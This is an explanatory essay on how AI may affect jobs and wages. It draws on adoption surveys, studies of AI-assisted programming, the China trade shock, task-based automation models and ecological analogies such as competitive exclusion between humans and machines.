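Surveys show steady but unspectacular growth in firms' use of AI. The share of American firms using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The Census Bureau asked the same question throughout, so a change of wording can't explain the rise. If adoption followed a logistic curve at that pace, it would reach half of all firms in a little over three years and 90% in about nine. A rise of four percentage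 points is weak evidence for such a projection, and a firm counts as a user whether AI does most of its work or drafts an occasional letter.

A technology can have many users who each use it only a little. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

Profits have changed even less than adoption. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. This is compatible with rapid revenue growth at AI companies, because their revenue is a cost to their customers. Customers may be paying for gains they expect later, or a minority of heavy users may already be gaining a great deal.

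### More code than software

Adjustment can be studied more closely in programming, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each step of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The researchers compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

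The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer and agents that work alone.

| Stage of production | Activity compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

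The gains shrink at each stage, which suggests that people are the bottleneck in reviewing and releasing software. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it. With this elasticity, in the earlier example of two equally important tasks, doing 2.8 times as much of one task would raise output by only 24%, and doing an unlimited amount would raise it by 26%.

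Demand may be another bottleneck. The number of new apps increased in most of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of them. Either the extra apps are poor, or people need time to find them. The data leave out software that firms build for themselves, where AI may be more valuable.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how one company adjusted to AI. In June 2025 its technology chief told engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year, and the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. It compares each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed.

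Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with experience. The company approached its target in the tenth month. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain, and the added pull requests were larger, so developers hadn't just split their work into smaller pieces. But each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rate of undone changes stayed flat.

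The gains grew with experience, as the J-curve predicts, but over ten months rather than fifty years. They were concentrated in newer codebases and barely present in old ones, which supports the argument about new firms. The size of the effect is uncertain, however, because conditions at this company were unusually favourable and developers chose when to adopt AI. Three new frontier models also came out during those ten months, and the study couldn't separate their effects from those of practice.

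Programming experience may also affect how much workers gain from AI. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code* reports that less experienced programmers used AI more often by the end of 2024, but experienced ones got nearly all the productivity gains. He and colleagues found similar gains at every level of seniority, possibly because the company they studied provided better tools and more support.

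### Adapting before numbers fall too low

Slow diffusion of AI gives people time to adapt. If change comes faster, they may lose their old work before they can find something else. Timing matters similarly in what ecologists call evolutionary rescue, where a population shrinking in a new environment survives because its well-adapted members multiply before the total falls so low that a single bad winter could wipe out the rest.

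Suppose the well-adapted members of a population increase by 20% per generation, while the rest decline at a fixed rate:

| Starting population | Well adapted at the start | Decline of the rest per generation | Lowest population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 50% | 436 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 80% | 223 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 50% | 71 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 50% | 44 |

If populations below 100 rarely survive, the first two will probably recover and the last two probably won't. In 2009, Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez similarly found that large populations of yeast were much more likely than small ones to recover from normally lethal amounts of salt.

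In the economic counterpart, a firm has to change its business before its cash runs out, and a displaced worker has to learn a new job before their savings run out. The faster an occupation shrinks, the more of its workers are displaced. Suppose careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread. An occupation could halve in 20 years without any layoffs if employers stopped hiring, because half the workers would retire. If it halved in five years, only an eighth of the original workforce would retire, and another three eighths would need other work. In an occupation of a million people, that is 75,000 a year. If retraining programmes could place only 50,000 a year, 125,000 people would still be waiting after five years.

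### The China shock

The best-studied recent case of change happening faster than adjustment is the rapid growth of Chinese exports to the United States in the 1990s and 2000s. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local areas whose industries competed with these imports to areas whose industries mostly didn't. To separate the effect of China's growth from changes in American demand, they used the rise of Chinese imports in other rich countries.

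*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) found that the shock stopped growing around 2010, but employment rates and incomes in the exposed areas were still depressed in 2019. Import competition explained about 55% of the fall in manufacturing employment as a share of the population.

In *Places versus People*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) then followed individual workers. Employment in exposed areas more than recovered after 2010, mostly through service jobs in fields such as health care and retail. But most of the new jobs went to young people and immigrants starting their first American jobs, and few went to former factory workers. The places recovered much as a population does in evolutionary rescue, through new members rather than changes in the old ones. A rise in total employment can therefore hide lasting losses among the original workers.

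Competition from Chinese imports hurt particular factory towns, while AI may affect office work in many cities at once. Fewer towns might then collapse, but displaced workers would also gain less by moving elsewhere.

### Foresight, insurance and law

Unlike yeast, people can prepare for a change before it comes. A worker who expects to lose a job can save or retrain while still employed. But retraining requires guessing which jobs will last. If a worker gives up $40,000 in wages to train for a job that pays $10,000 a year more, the training pays for itself after four years. If AI takes over the new job after three, the worker ends up $10,000 worse off than without the training.

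Insurance can give people more time to adjust, much as a larger starting population gives a declining species more time to adapt in evolutionary rescue. People can also share the gains with those who lose out, and governments can slow a change by phasing it in, though this also delays the benefits. When a firm fails, its workers and equipment can move to other firms, so an economy can survive many failures that would be deaths in the biological model.

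The China shock shows that people don't always use these options well. Since the 1960s, the United States had run a programme for workers displaced by trade, but Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that exposed areas received much more additional money through disability benefits than through that programme.

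## New niches for people and machines

Competition from Chinese imports destroyed American jobs and slowed the appearance of new kinds of work. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, found that occupations more exposed to these imports gained fewer new job titles between 1990 and 2018, though they hadn't lagged behind in the two decades before the import shock. How people fare alongside advanced AI will likewise depend on how fast new roles appear and old ones vanish.

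### The race between automation and new tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo modelled these two forces in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). Imagine every task in the economy in a row, from the oldest to the newest, with the length of the row fixed at 1. Machines do the tasks up to a boundary I, and people do the rest, up to the newest task, N. Automation moves I forward. A new task moves N forward, and the oldest task drops off the other end. In the simplest version, where the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1:

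$$\text{labour's share of income} = N - I$$

Suppose people do 60% of tasks. If machines take over 1% of all tasks each year and new tasks for people also make up 1%, people's share stays at 60%, although the work keeps changing. If automation speeds up to 2% a year and new tasks stay at 1%, people's share falls by one percentage point a year and reaches 40% after 20 years.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also describe a force that can keep automation and the creation of new tasks in balance. Automation makes labour cheaper relative to machines, so inventors gain less from automating the next task and more from finding new tasks for people. But if machines become cheap enough relative to wages, automating everything is profitable, and the model ends with no tasks left for people.

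Labour's share of income has both risen and fallen over the decades, and the variety of work has grown. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that automation alone can't explain this, because it would have pushed labour's share steadily down and crowded people into fewer and fewer activities.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, attribute three decades of slower employment growth in the United States partly to faster automation and partly to slower creation of new tasks. Labour's share of income in the country has fallen by about six percentage points since the early 2000s.

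### Counting new jobs since 1940

The US census asks people to describe their job in their own words. Clerks match each answer to a list of about 35,000 titles, and if an answer that doesn't fit keeps appearing, their managers may add it. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of this list between 1930 and 2018 and discarded titles that only reworded existing ones. The additions include airplane designer in 1950, mental-health counsellor in 1970, artificial intelligence specialist in 2000 and sommelier in 2010. A new title often means that an existing speciality has become common; waiters, for example, were recommending wine long before 2010.

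By this method, about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked under job titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production jobs. The census didn't publish the number of workers per title, so the estimate assumes that each occupation's workers are spread evenly across its titles. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, the estimate counts 5% of its workers as doing new work.

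For their later paper, Autor and colleagues had access to what individual workers had written. They found that 18.3% of workers in 2011–2023 had jobs introduced since 1970, whereas the older method implies about one in three. If the 60% figure is too high by the same proportion, the true share is about a third. The error is probably smaller for the 60% figure, which covers a longer period, because older titles have had more time to attract workers. A third and 60% are both large shares, but neither measures the net gain in work, because the Census Bureau rarely removes titles that are no longer used.

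The 2024 study compared the text of American patents since 1920 with descriptions of occupations to find out where new work comes from. It classed patents as augmentation if they resembled what workers produce, and as automation if they resembled the tasks workers perform. A method of strengthening fingernails counts as augmentation because it gives nail technicians something new to sell, while a mail-sorting machine counts as automation.

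Over a decade, employment grows by about 0.36 percentage points more in an occupation with 10% more augmentation patents, and by about 0.42 points less in one with 10% more automation patents. These estimates use earlier breakthrough inventions to separate the effect of technology from other causes of growth. Augmentation also leads to new job titles, while automation does not. Many occupations receive both kinds of patent at once, so the number of inventions in a field does not reliably predict its future employment.

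New work doesn't necessarily appear where old work disappears. Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then, it has mostly been in well-paid professions and, for people without degrees, in low-paid services. Workers with advanced degrees are 2.9 percentage points more likely to hold a new type of job than workers who finished high school, even within the same occupation, industry and county. The people who take new jobs are often not the ones who lost old jobs, as the China shock also showed.

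### Beavers, finches and generalists

Living things also create niches, for themselves and for others. A beaver that dams a stream makes a pond where frogs and ducks can live, and drowns the trees that grew there. Ecologists call this niche construction. The largest case is probably the oxygen that bacteria began to release more than two billion years ago, which was poisonous to many existing microbes but later made animals possible. Technology has similar effects. Electricity created work for electricians and took it away from lamplighters.

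When a new environment opens up, one species can split into many, a process called adaptive radiation. The finches of the Galápagos descend from a single species that arrived from the mainland, and now include more than a dozen species with beaks suited to different foods.

*Effects of resource competition on evolution and adaptive radiation* (Koniakhin, 2019) simulates species that compete for several resources. Each species has a score for how effectively it harvests each resource, and its scores can't add up to more than 1. Suppose there are two resources, each able to feed 100 animals if harvested perfectly. A generalist species that scores 0.5 on both can reach a population of 100, while two specialist species that each score 1 on a different resource can reach 100 each.

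In the simulations, species specialise quickly when resources are steady, but generalists do better when resources fluctuate. No usable resource goes unused for long. By analogy, narrow experts do well in a steady economy, but workers who can switch to other work do better when the economy changes rapidly.

The limit on the total score matters most for AI. A person who spends ten years becoming a surgeon can't spend the same ten years becoming a lawyer, but a large AI model can learn both medicine and law without giving up much of either, and copies of it can practise both at once. Without the limit, a generalist could score 1 on both resources and fill both niches by itself, so new technology could create many kinds of jobs without creating more kinds of workers.

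### More combinations than anyone can test

Growth theory also has an account of how new things make further new things possible. In *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998), researchers produce new ideas by combining old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes Weitzman's example of Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials while searching for a light-bulb filament.

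Suppose researchers start with ten ideas, and one in five pairs produces a useful new idea. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, which yield nine new ideas. The table compares researchers who can test every new pair with those who can test at most 100 pairs per round.

| Round | Ideas if researchers test every pair | Ideas if they test at most 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 2 | 44 | 39 |
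| 3 | 199 | 59 |
| 4 | 3,950 | 79 |

By the fourth round, the first group has to test almost 19,000 pairs. The second group adds 20 ideas per round no matter how many combinations remain untested. Weitzman concludes that growth is ultimately limited by the ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones, because there are always more than enough possibilities.

AI could raise that limit, but the number of possible pairs would soon exceed the new one. If AI allowed the second group to test 10,000 pairs per round, the group would keep pace with the first for only two more rounds, then add 2,000 ideas per round. Growth would stay exponential only if testing capacity also grew exponentially.

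The number of combinations grows even faster when they can include more than two ideas. Jones (2022) notes that N ingredients make 2^N recipes if each is either in or out. Ten ingredients make about 1,000 recipes, 20 make a million and 30 make a billion. A laboratory that becomes 1,000 times as fast can therefore add only ten more ingredients if it is to test every recipe in the same time.

Most recipes are worthless, and only the best one matters. In Jones's theory, its quality depends on the number of recipes tried and on how rare the very good ones are. Suppose quality follows an exponential distribution, in which each extra point of quality makes a recipe about 63% rarer. The best of 1,000 recipes then scores about 7.5 on average, and the best of a million about 14.4. Trying 1,000 times as many recipes therefore less than doubles the score. This is why the number of recipes can grow explosively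 while the economy grows at an ordinary exponential rate.

A glut of ideas also creates work in choosing between them. This is already happening in programming, where AI writes code faster than people can review it. But people will keep this niche only while their judgement is better or cheaper than a machine's.

### Who fills a new niche

Acemoglu and Restrepo's model assumes that people have a comparative advantage in new tasks, so those tasks go to people. That assumption was reasonable for most of history. A power loom could weave but couldn't learn to repair looms, so only people could take that job. The assumption becomes much less plausible if a machine can learn unfamiliar work as fast as a person.

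What then matters is the delay between the appearance of a task and its automation. If tasks appear at a steady rate, the number of recent tasks in human hands is:

$$\text{tasks held by people} = \text{new tasks per year} \times \text{years before automation}$$

If 100 new tasks appear each year and machines take over each one after 30 years, people hold 3,000 tasks at any time. If the delay falls to three years, they hold only 300, and new tasks would have to appear ten times as fast to keep the total at 3,000. Faster technological progress might create tasks that quickly, but jobs that last only three years may not repay the cost of training.

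People had decades to adapt to past technologies. According to NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026), which summarises research by Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, a technology's presence in the job market peaks about 35 years after its introduction. About 57% of the jobs connected with a technology require a degree when it is new, compared with 34% after 80 years. Educated workers learn a new technology first, and the work then spreads to others as it becomes standardised. If AI took over standardised work within a few years, most of these later jobs might never exist.

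Pay follows a similar course. Autor and colleagues found that jobs introduced between 2000 and 2018 pay almost 5% more than comparable older jobs. Jobs introduced in the 1980s and 1990s pay about 1.6% more, and those from the 1970s pay slightly less. They attribute this pattern to new expertise being scarce at first and losing value as more people acquire it, though the data can't rule out that the newest jobs would have paid better anyway. If they are right, AI could end the scarcity abruptly, because once one copy of a model learns a skill, every copy can have it.

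There are still reasons to expect people to get some of the new work. An entirely new task comes with few examples to train on, and current AI learns on the job less well than people do. If machines are scarce, people could also keep tasks that machines would do better, because the machines are needed elsewhere. But these reasons only suggest that machines will take over the new work later, and they weaken as AI learns from fewer examples and chips become cheaper. Even if technology has always created new jobs for people, we can't infer from that how long the delay will be.

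Evidence on occupations created by the current wave of AI is limited. The census list that Autor and colleagues use was last updated in 2018, so their count misses every title that appeared later. "Prompt engineer", a person who writes instructions for AI models, became a fashionable job title in 2023. Instructions for newer models didn't need to be written as carefully, and much of the work soon became an ordinary part of other jobs. This is only one example, but it illustrates how a niche can open and shrink within a few years.

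Large investments tend to create specialities. Autor and colleagues found that government-funded factories built during the Second World War led to new kinds of work nearby. In MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers*, Autor says that "wherever we make new investments, we end up getting new specializations". Data centres will probably create new specialities for electricians and cooling engineers. But machines may now be able to learn this work too, which they could not do in the wartime factories.

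### Machines that work for other machines

Some niches may never involve people. Autor and colleagues think it plausible that automation creates new tasks for machines, but they couldn't measure any because their data came from census forms, which record only people's jobs.

Very small transactions are a likely new niche for machines. If a person needs five minutes to arrange a purchase and their time is worth $30 an hour, any purchase that saves less than $2.50 isn't worth arranging. An AI agent that can arrange purchases for a cent each makes much smaller deals worthwhile, such as buying a single weather reading or renting a chip for a few seconds. This work doesn't take jobs from people, because without the agent it wouldn't be done at all.

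Agents can then become customers for other agents. One might check another's code, compare suppliers or detect fraud, much as a tree provides niches for insects, which provide niches for birds. Suppose people spend $100 on the services of AI agents, and every agent spends 30% of its income on other agents. Total payments come to about $143, but people still receive only $100 worth of services. The volume of payments among agents therefore doesn't measure how much wealth they create.

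Early experiments suggest that such markets may also work badly. In 2025, Microsoft researchers released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which some AI agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. Leading models came close to the best possible outcome, but only if a search tool first gave them good options, and they did much worse as the market grew. All the models also tended to accept the first offer, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better one. In such a market, the quickest seller would win the niche even if its product was poor. Better models may overcome this bias, so the result is weak evidence about future markets.

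Markets among machines could create some human work, such as supervision. But if the number of agents and the number that one person can supervise both doubled each year, the agent population would grow about 1,000-fold in ten years without requiring more supervisors.

### Work that customers or laws reserve for people

People may also keep jobs that machines could do better. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and chess programs have since become far stronger than any person, yet audiences still prefer to watch people play. In experiments published in 2015, Christoph Fuchs and colleagues found that customers liked products more when a label said they were handmade, partly because handmade things seemed to "contain love". This preference seems fairly narrow, since buyers preferred handmade gifts for people they loved but not for more distant acquaintances.

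Census data provide broader evidence that people want more services as they get richer, but don't show whether they want a person to provide them. Autor and colleagues classify only about a third of recent new-work employment as connected with technology, down from 46% in 1950. The rest includes jobs such as drama therapist and conference planner, which arose more from changing tastes and higher incomes. Most of these jobs appeared before customers could choose a machine to do the work.

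The size of this niche depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between human services and everything else. Suppose human services start at 5% of all spending, and machine-made products then become 100 times cheaper relative to those services.

| Elasticity of substitution | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.05% |

Therapy and washing machines plausibly have a low elasticity of substitution, since cheaper washing machines don't reduce the need for therapy. A low elasticity is much less plausible between human and AI therapists. Human services could therefore become a large part of the economy if customers care whether a human provides them, or almost disappear if they don't.

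People have enough time for such services to employ many workers. If half of a country's population works 1,800 hours a year, it supplies about two and a half hours of work per inhabitant per day. Giving everyone an hour a day of one-to-one teaching, care or coaching would take about 40% of that. Performances need far fewer workers, because one quartet can play for a thousand people, or for millions through a recording.

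Jobs that depend on trust may be less secure. Lift operators kept working for decades after push-button lifts became available, partly because passengers were nervous about riding without an operator. Once passengers got used to automatic lifts, the occupation almost vanished. Patients might similarly insist on a human doctor until they have seen enough good results from machines. The preference for humans could last longer where customers want someone to hold responsible, since losing a licence would penalise a doctor but not a machine.

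The law can reserve a job for people regardless of what customers want. American rules require at least two pilots on scheduled airliners, although computers already do much of the flying. Such a rule protects the job, but the work may shrink to watching a machine. It also keeps pilots' wages in the ticket price, which gives airlines a reason to lobby against it.

Sytsma's Tool World can be read as the extreme case, in which no AI is allowed to fully replace a human worker. Sytsma estimates that safety and other benefits outside the model would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual output, depending on attitudes to risk, to make up for the growth lost by 2045. Reserving only a few roles for people, such as judges and jurors, would reduce growth far less but also employ far fewer people.

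## Competition between humans and machines for the same niches

If custom and law reserve only a few jobs for people, most workers will have to compete with machines for the rest. The economic theory of comparative advantage implies that people will still have work even if machines are better at everything, but the ecological principle of competitive exclusion implies that whichever population makes better use of a shared resource will displace the other.

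### Better at everything, but busy elsewhere

A worker has a comparative advantage in a job if they give up less than others do by spending their time on it. The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) applies this idea to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. In his example, a given amount of computing power can produce either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. Suppose the doctor could do $50 worth of engineering in the same time.

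If the AI sees the patient and the doctor does the engineering, together they produce $1,050, compared with $2,200 if they swap. The doctor therefore keeps the job of seeing the patient, although the AI is five times better at it.

This argument requires a limit on AI that doesn't apply to people, which Smith identifies as computing power. Econlib makes the same case, with time as the constraint on people and computing power as the constraint on AI. Smith thinks the argument holds even if chips become extremely cheap, because a richer society would spend more on AI's most valuable uses and so bid up the price of computing.

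But the price stays high only if demand for computing keeps growing faster than supply. Suppose owners can supply another unit of computing for $100 an hour. If a unit earns $2,000 an hour, they will keep building until the next one earns about $100. A patient can then buy an AI appointment for $100. If that is as good as five human appointments, the human doctor can charge at most $20 for each. Medicine is still the doctor's comparative advantage, but that doesn't guarantee the doctor will earn enough to live on.

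Comparative advantage takes the number of machines as given and lets wages adjust, while competitive exclusion has no wages and lets the number of machines grow until they have used up the resource. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, argues more generally that the simplifying assumptions behind comparative advantage fail far from the situations the theory was designed for.

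### Forty-two people and 117 machines

The Lotka-Volterra equations add a rival's numbers to the brake in the logistic curve. Hernández-García, López and colleagues (2009), in *Species competition*, mention rival technologies in the same market as one application. With H for humans and M for machines, an example is:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = r_H H\left(1 - \frac{H + 0.5M}{100}\right) \qquad \frac{dM}{dt} = r_M M\left(1 - \frac{M + 0.8H}{150}\right)$$

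Each quantity has an economic counterpart:

| Quantity | Value | Meaning in an economy |
|---|---|---|
| Human capacity | 100 | Workers the market would support without machines |
| Machine capacity | 150 | Machines that demand, chips and electricity would support without people |
| Effect of a machine on humans | 0.5 | Each machine takes half a worker's share of the market |
| Effect of a human on machines | 0.8 | Each worker takes up 80% of the room one machine needs |
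| Growth rates r_H and r_M | Any positive number | How fast people can enter the work and firms can add machines |

Both populations stop changing when H + 0.5M = 100 and M + 0.8H = 150, which gives about 42 humans and 117 machines. Ecologists test whether two populations can coexist by checking whether each could grow from very small numbers while the other is at full capacity. *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem* (Stevenson, 2022) uses this test. At full capacity, 150 machines take up 75 of the 100 human places, so a few humans could still multiply. In the reverse case, 100 humans take up 80 of the 150 machine places, so a few machines could also multiply.

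Cheaper chips or electricity would raise machine capacity:

| Machine capacity | Humans | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0 |
| 120 | 67 | 67 |
| 150 | 42 | 117 |
| 180 | 17 | 167 |
| 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 250 | 0 | 250 |

At a capacity of 200, the machines take up all 100 human places. More versatile machines would have the same effect without any increase in capacity. If each machine took 0.7 of a worker's share instead of 0.5, a capacity of 150 would eliminate the humans.

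The growth rates affect only how fast the populations change. With 250 machines in place, the human population shrinks at a quarter of the rate at which it could grow without competition. If it could grow 20% a year, it shrinks 5% a year, and the number of workers halves about every 14 years.

The example also shows that the two standard results disagree because comparative advantage assumes something like a cap on the number of machines. If a law capped that number at 117, then 42 people would keep their places even if machine capacity rose to 250 or 2,500.

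The equations leave out laws of this kind, as well as property and trade, so a result of zero humans means only that nobody earns a living in this market. Machines can only harm workers in these equations, whereas in a real economy an AI engineer might make the doctor's patients richer and so raise the doctor's pay. When demand for human work falls, wages drop but the number of people stays roughly the same, whereas an animal population would shrink. The economic and ecological results therefore agree only when wages fall below the cost of living.

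### When wages rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model those wages. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can. In their model, machines can do a share m of all tasks, and people can do all of them. A unit of capital does as much as a worker on any task that machines can do, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. Labour is scarce, and workers earn more than a unit of capital does, as long as:

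$$\frac{K}{L} > \frac{m}{1-m}$$

K is the stock of capital and L is the number of workers. With ten units of capital per worker, labour is scarce until machines can do 10/11 (about 91%) of the tasks. The table applies the model's formulas to this case, with an elasticity of 0.5.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 |
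| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 |

Wages rise at first because plentiful capital takes over some tasks and people can concentrate on the rest. Later they fall because the same number of workers crowd into fewer tasks. Once machines can do 91% of tasks, some workers have to do tasks that machines can do equally well, so a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns. Wages therefore collapse before automation is complete, while output is at its highest.

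More capital would raise the threshold, so in the long run wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, capital eventually grows by 18% a year. If some tasks always remain for people but their share shrinks by 1% a year, wages grow by 2% a year. If the share shrinks by 9% a year, wages grow by 18%, but if it shrinks by 15%, they grow by only 6%. Above 18%, wages fall to the return on a unit of capital and stay there. If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse no matter how much people invest.

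They simulate four scenarios:

- In business as usual, the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year. Output grows by about 2% a year and wages keep pace.
- If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before the end.
- If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three.
- If AI quickly automates many tasks but a long tail remains, wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

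New jobs don't necessarily help workers in this model, because they recombine old tasks. For example, a prompt engineer reads, evaluates and decides whether to try again, all of which people did before chatbots existed. If machines can do each of those tasks, they can do the new job too.

A shortage of natural resources makes workers worse off. When Korinek and Suh give a fixed supply of minerals a 10% share of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years. Labour needs capital to keep growing in order to stay scarce, but the fixed supply acts as a carrying capacity that limits how much capital is worth accumulating.

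### Paid by the computing they save

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do all work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, perhaps including live performance, which doesn't. AI eventually does all kinds of bottleneck work, though people may still work alongside it. Wages in that work approach the value of the computing needed to replace a worker:

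$$\text{wage} = \text{value of a unit of computing} \times \text{units needed to replace the worker}$$

If replacing an accountant takes 50 units of computing, and each unit produces $1,000 of output a year, the accountant earns $50,000. In this model, the value of a unit eventually becomes constant, so the accountant still earns $50,000 when there are 100 times as many chips. In Hanson's model, wages instead keep falling as machines get cheaper. People who do supplementary work earn less than their replacement would cost, since otherwise automating their work would be profitable.

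Restrepo also explains why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people some of the bottleneck work. If machines did half of that work and people did the other half, the machines' half would keep expanding while the human half stayed the same size. The economy could keep growing only by using machines for both halves. Similarly, when a huge country trades with a tiny one, the huge country may produce both goods and set their relative price.

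Labour's share of income approaches zero as a result. It can be no higher than the human share of all computing, where each worker counts as the computing needed to replace them. If that were 10¹⁷ operations a second, which is within the range of estimates for a human brain, eight billion people would count as 8 × 10²⁶. According to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), the world had about 10²² operations a second of AI computing in 2025. If this doubled every year, it would match the human total after about 16 years, and seven years later labour's share would be below 1%. Estimates for the brain extend at least tenfold in either direction, and each factor of ten moves these dates by three or four years. AI might also need far more or far less computing than a brain to do the same job.

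A shrinking share doesn't have to mean lower pay. Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their pre-AGI level, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. But this guarantee covers workers as a group, so individual workers can still lose. It also compares the future with an economy that has no computing power, and the model leaves out ordinary equipment. If a worker's current pay depends on plentiful machines, as at the peak in the table above, that pay could fall a long way before reaching such a floor. As Restrepo notes, the argument fails if the zone also needs land, energy or other scarce resources, because the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for them.

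People may also keep doing some bottleneck work for longer than he assumes. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* points out that tasks people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, often take enormous amounts of computing. If they take enough, people could keep doing them for a long time, or forever if computing stops growing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the real bottleneck is the cost of having people check AI's work, because unchecked AI labour can produce results that look valuable but aren't.

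### Tractors, horses and votes

In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief warned that machines might make workers less important and then replace them, as tractors had done to farm horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. Horses kept a comparative advantage in pulling things throughout, but this didn't prevent their decline. According to Smith's essay, they needed urban land for stables and people's time for their care, and owners found more profitable uses for both. Food had become cheaper, so it wasn't the problem.

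Smith thinks people and AI could compete for energy, and he treats this case as an exception to his own argument. If AI companies could turn extra energy directly into extra computing, they might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford fuel or even food. He doubts that energy alone will limit computing, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little. But each new generation of factories also makes much more powerful chips, so that trend doesn't show that computing will stay scarce. In a preface added in 2026, Smith calls for laws to keep data centres from using too much of the energy and land that people need. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) considers the same exception in a model of bargaining between people and AI.

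Economists who reject the horse comparison point out that people, unlike horses, buy things. *AI and the future of labor demand* (2026) quotes Brian Albrecht's observation that demand for human labour would reach zero only if none of the money people spent went to a human worker, not even the factory's cleaner. That is unlikely, but workers would be in trouble long before then, because wages could fall below the cost of living.

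A stronger reply is that people, unlike horses, own assets. Suppose a worker earns $40,000 in wages and $5,000 from $100,000 of savings, and the wage then drops to $10,000. To keep the same income at a 5% return, the worker would need $700,000 in savings. People who own a lot of shares might quickly gain enough to replace their lost wages in a booming economy, but the poorer half of American households own only about 2.5% of household wealth.

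People can also vote to share the gains. If output per person grew fivefold, a 20% tax on output, divided equally, would give everyone today's average income without any work. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing as a public resource whose returns everyone shares. People who lost their jobs would then still have a livelihood, provided that voters kept enough power to pass and enforce such policies.

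### How a weaker competitor can survive

In ecological models, a weaker competitor may still survive, though often in much smaller numbers. The simplest reason is that the two populations use different resources. *Species clustering in competitive Lotka-Volterra models* shows that when many species share exactly the same niche but differ in efficiency, only one survives. Species with more distinct niches compete less. If the competition effects in the earlier example were both 0.1, a machine capacity of 600 would still leave about 40 humans alongside 596 machines.

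People eat food and machines run on electricity, so their needs overlap less than those of two grazing animals. They could still compete for land, for example if solar farms displaced crops. Even a small overlap matters if the machine population can grow without limit. If machines' competitive effect on humans were 0.1, humans would disappear once machine capacity reached 1,000.

The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson proposed another reason in 1961 why competitors can coexist. He asked why so many species of plankton live on the same few nutrients in the same water, and suggested that the seasons change before any species can eliminate the rest. As Stevenson describes Hutchinson's condition, coexistence is possible if the environment changes in about the time one species would take to exclude the others.

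Stevenson simulated two species that forage for the same food. In a constant environment, the faster breeders always eliminated the slower ones, after 654 generations on average in one pairing and 1,223 in another. When the environment alternated between summer and winter, the two species could coexist, in some runs for more than a million generations, but only within narrow ranges of conditions. The slower breeders built up reserves that carried them through the winter, while the faster ones recovered quickly in spring.

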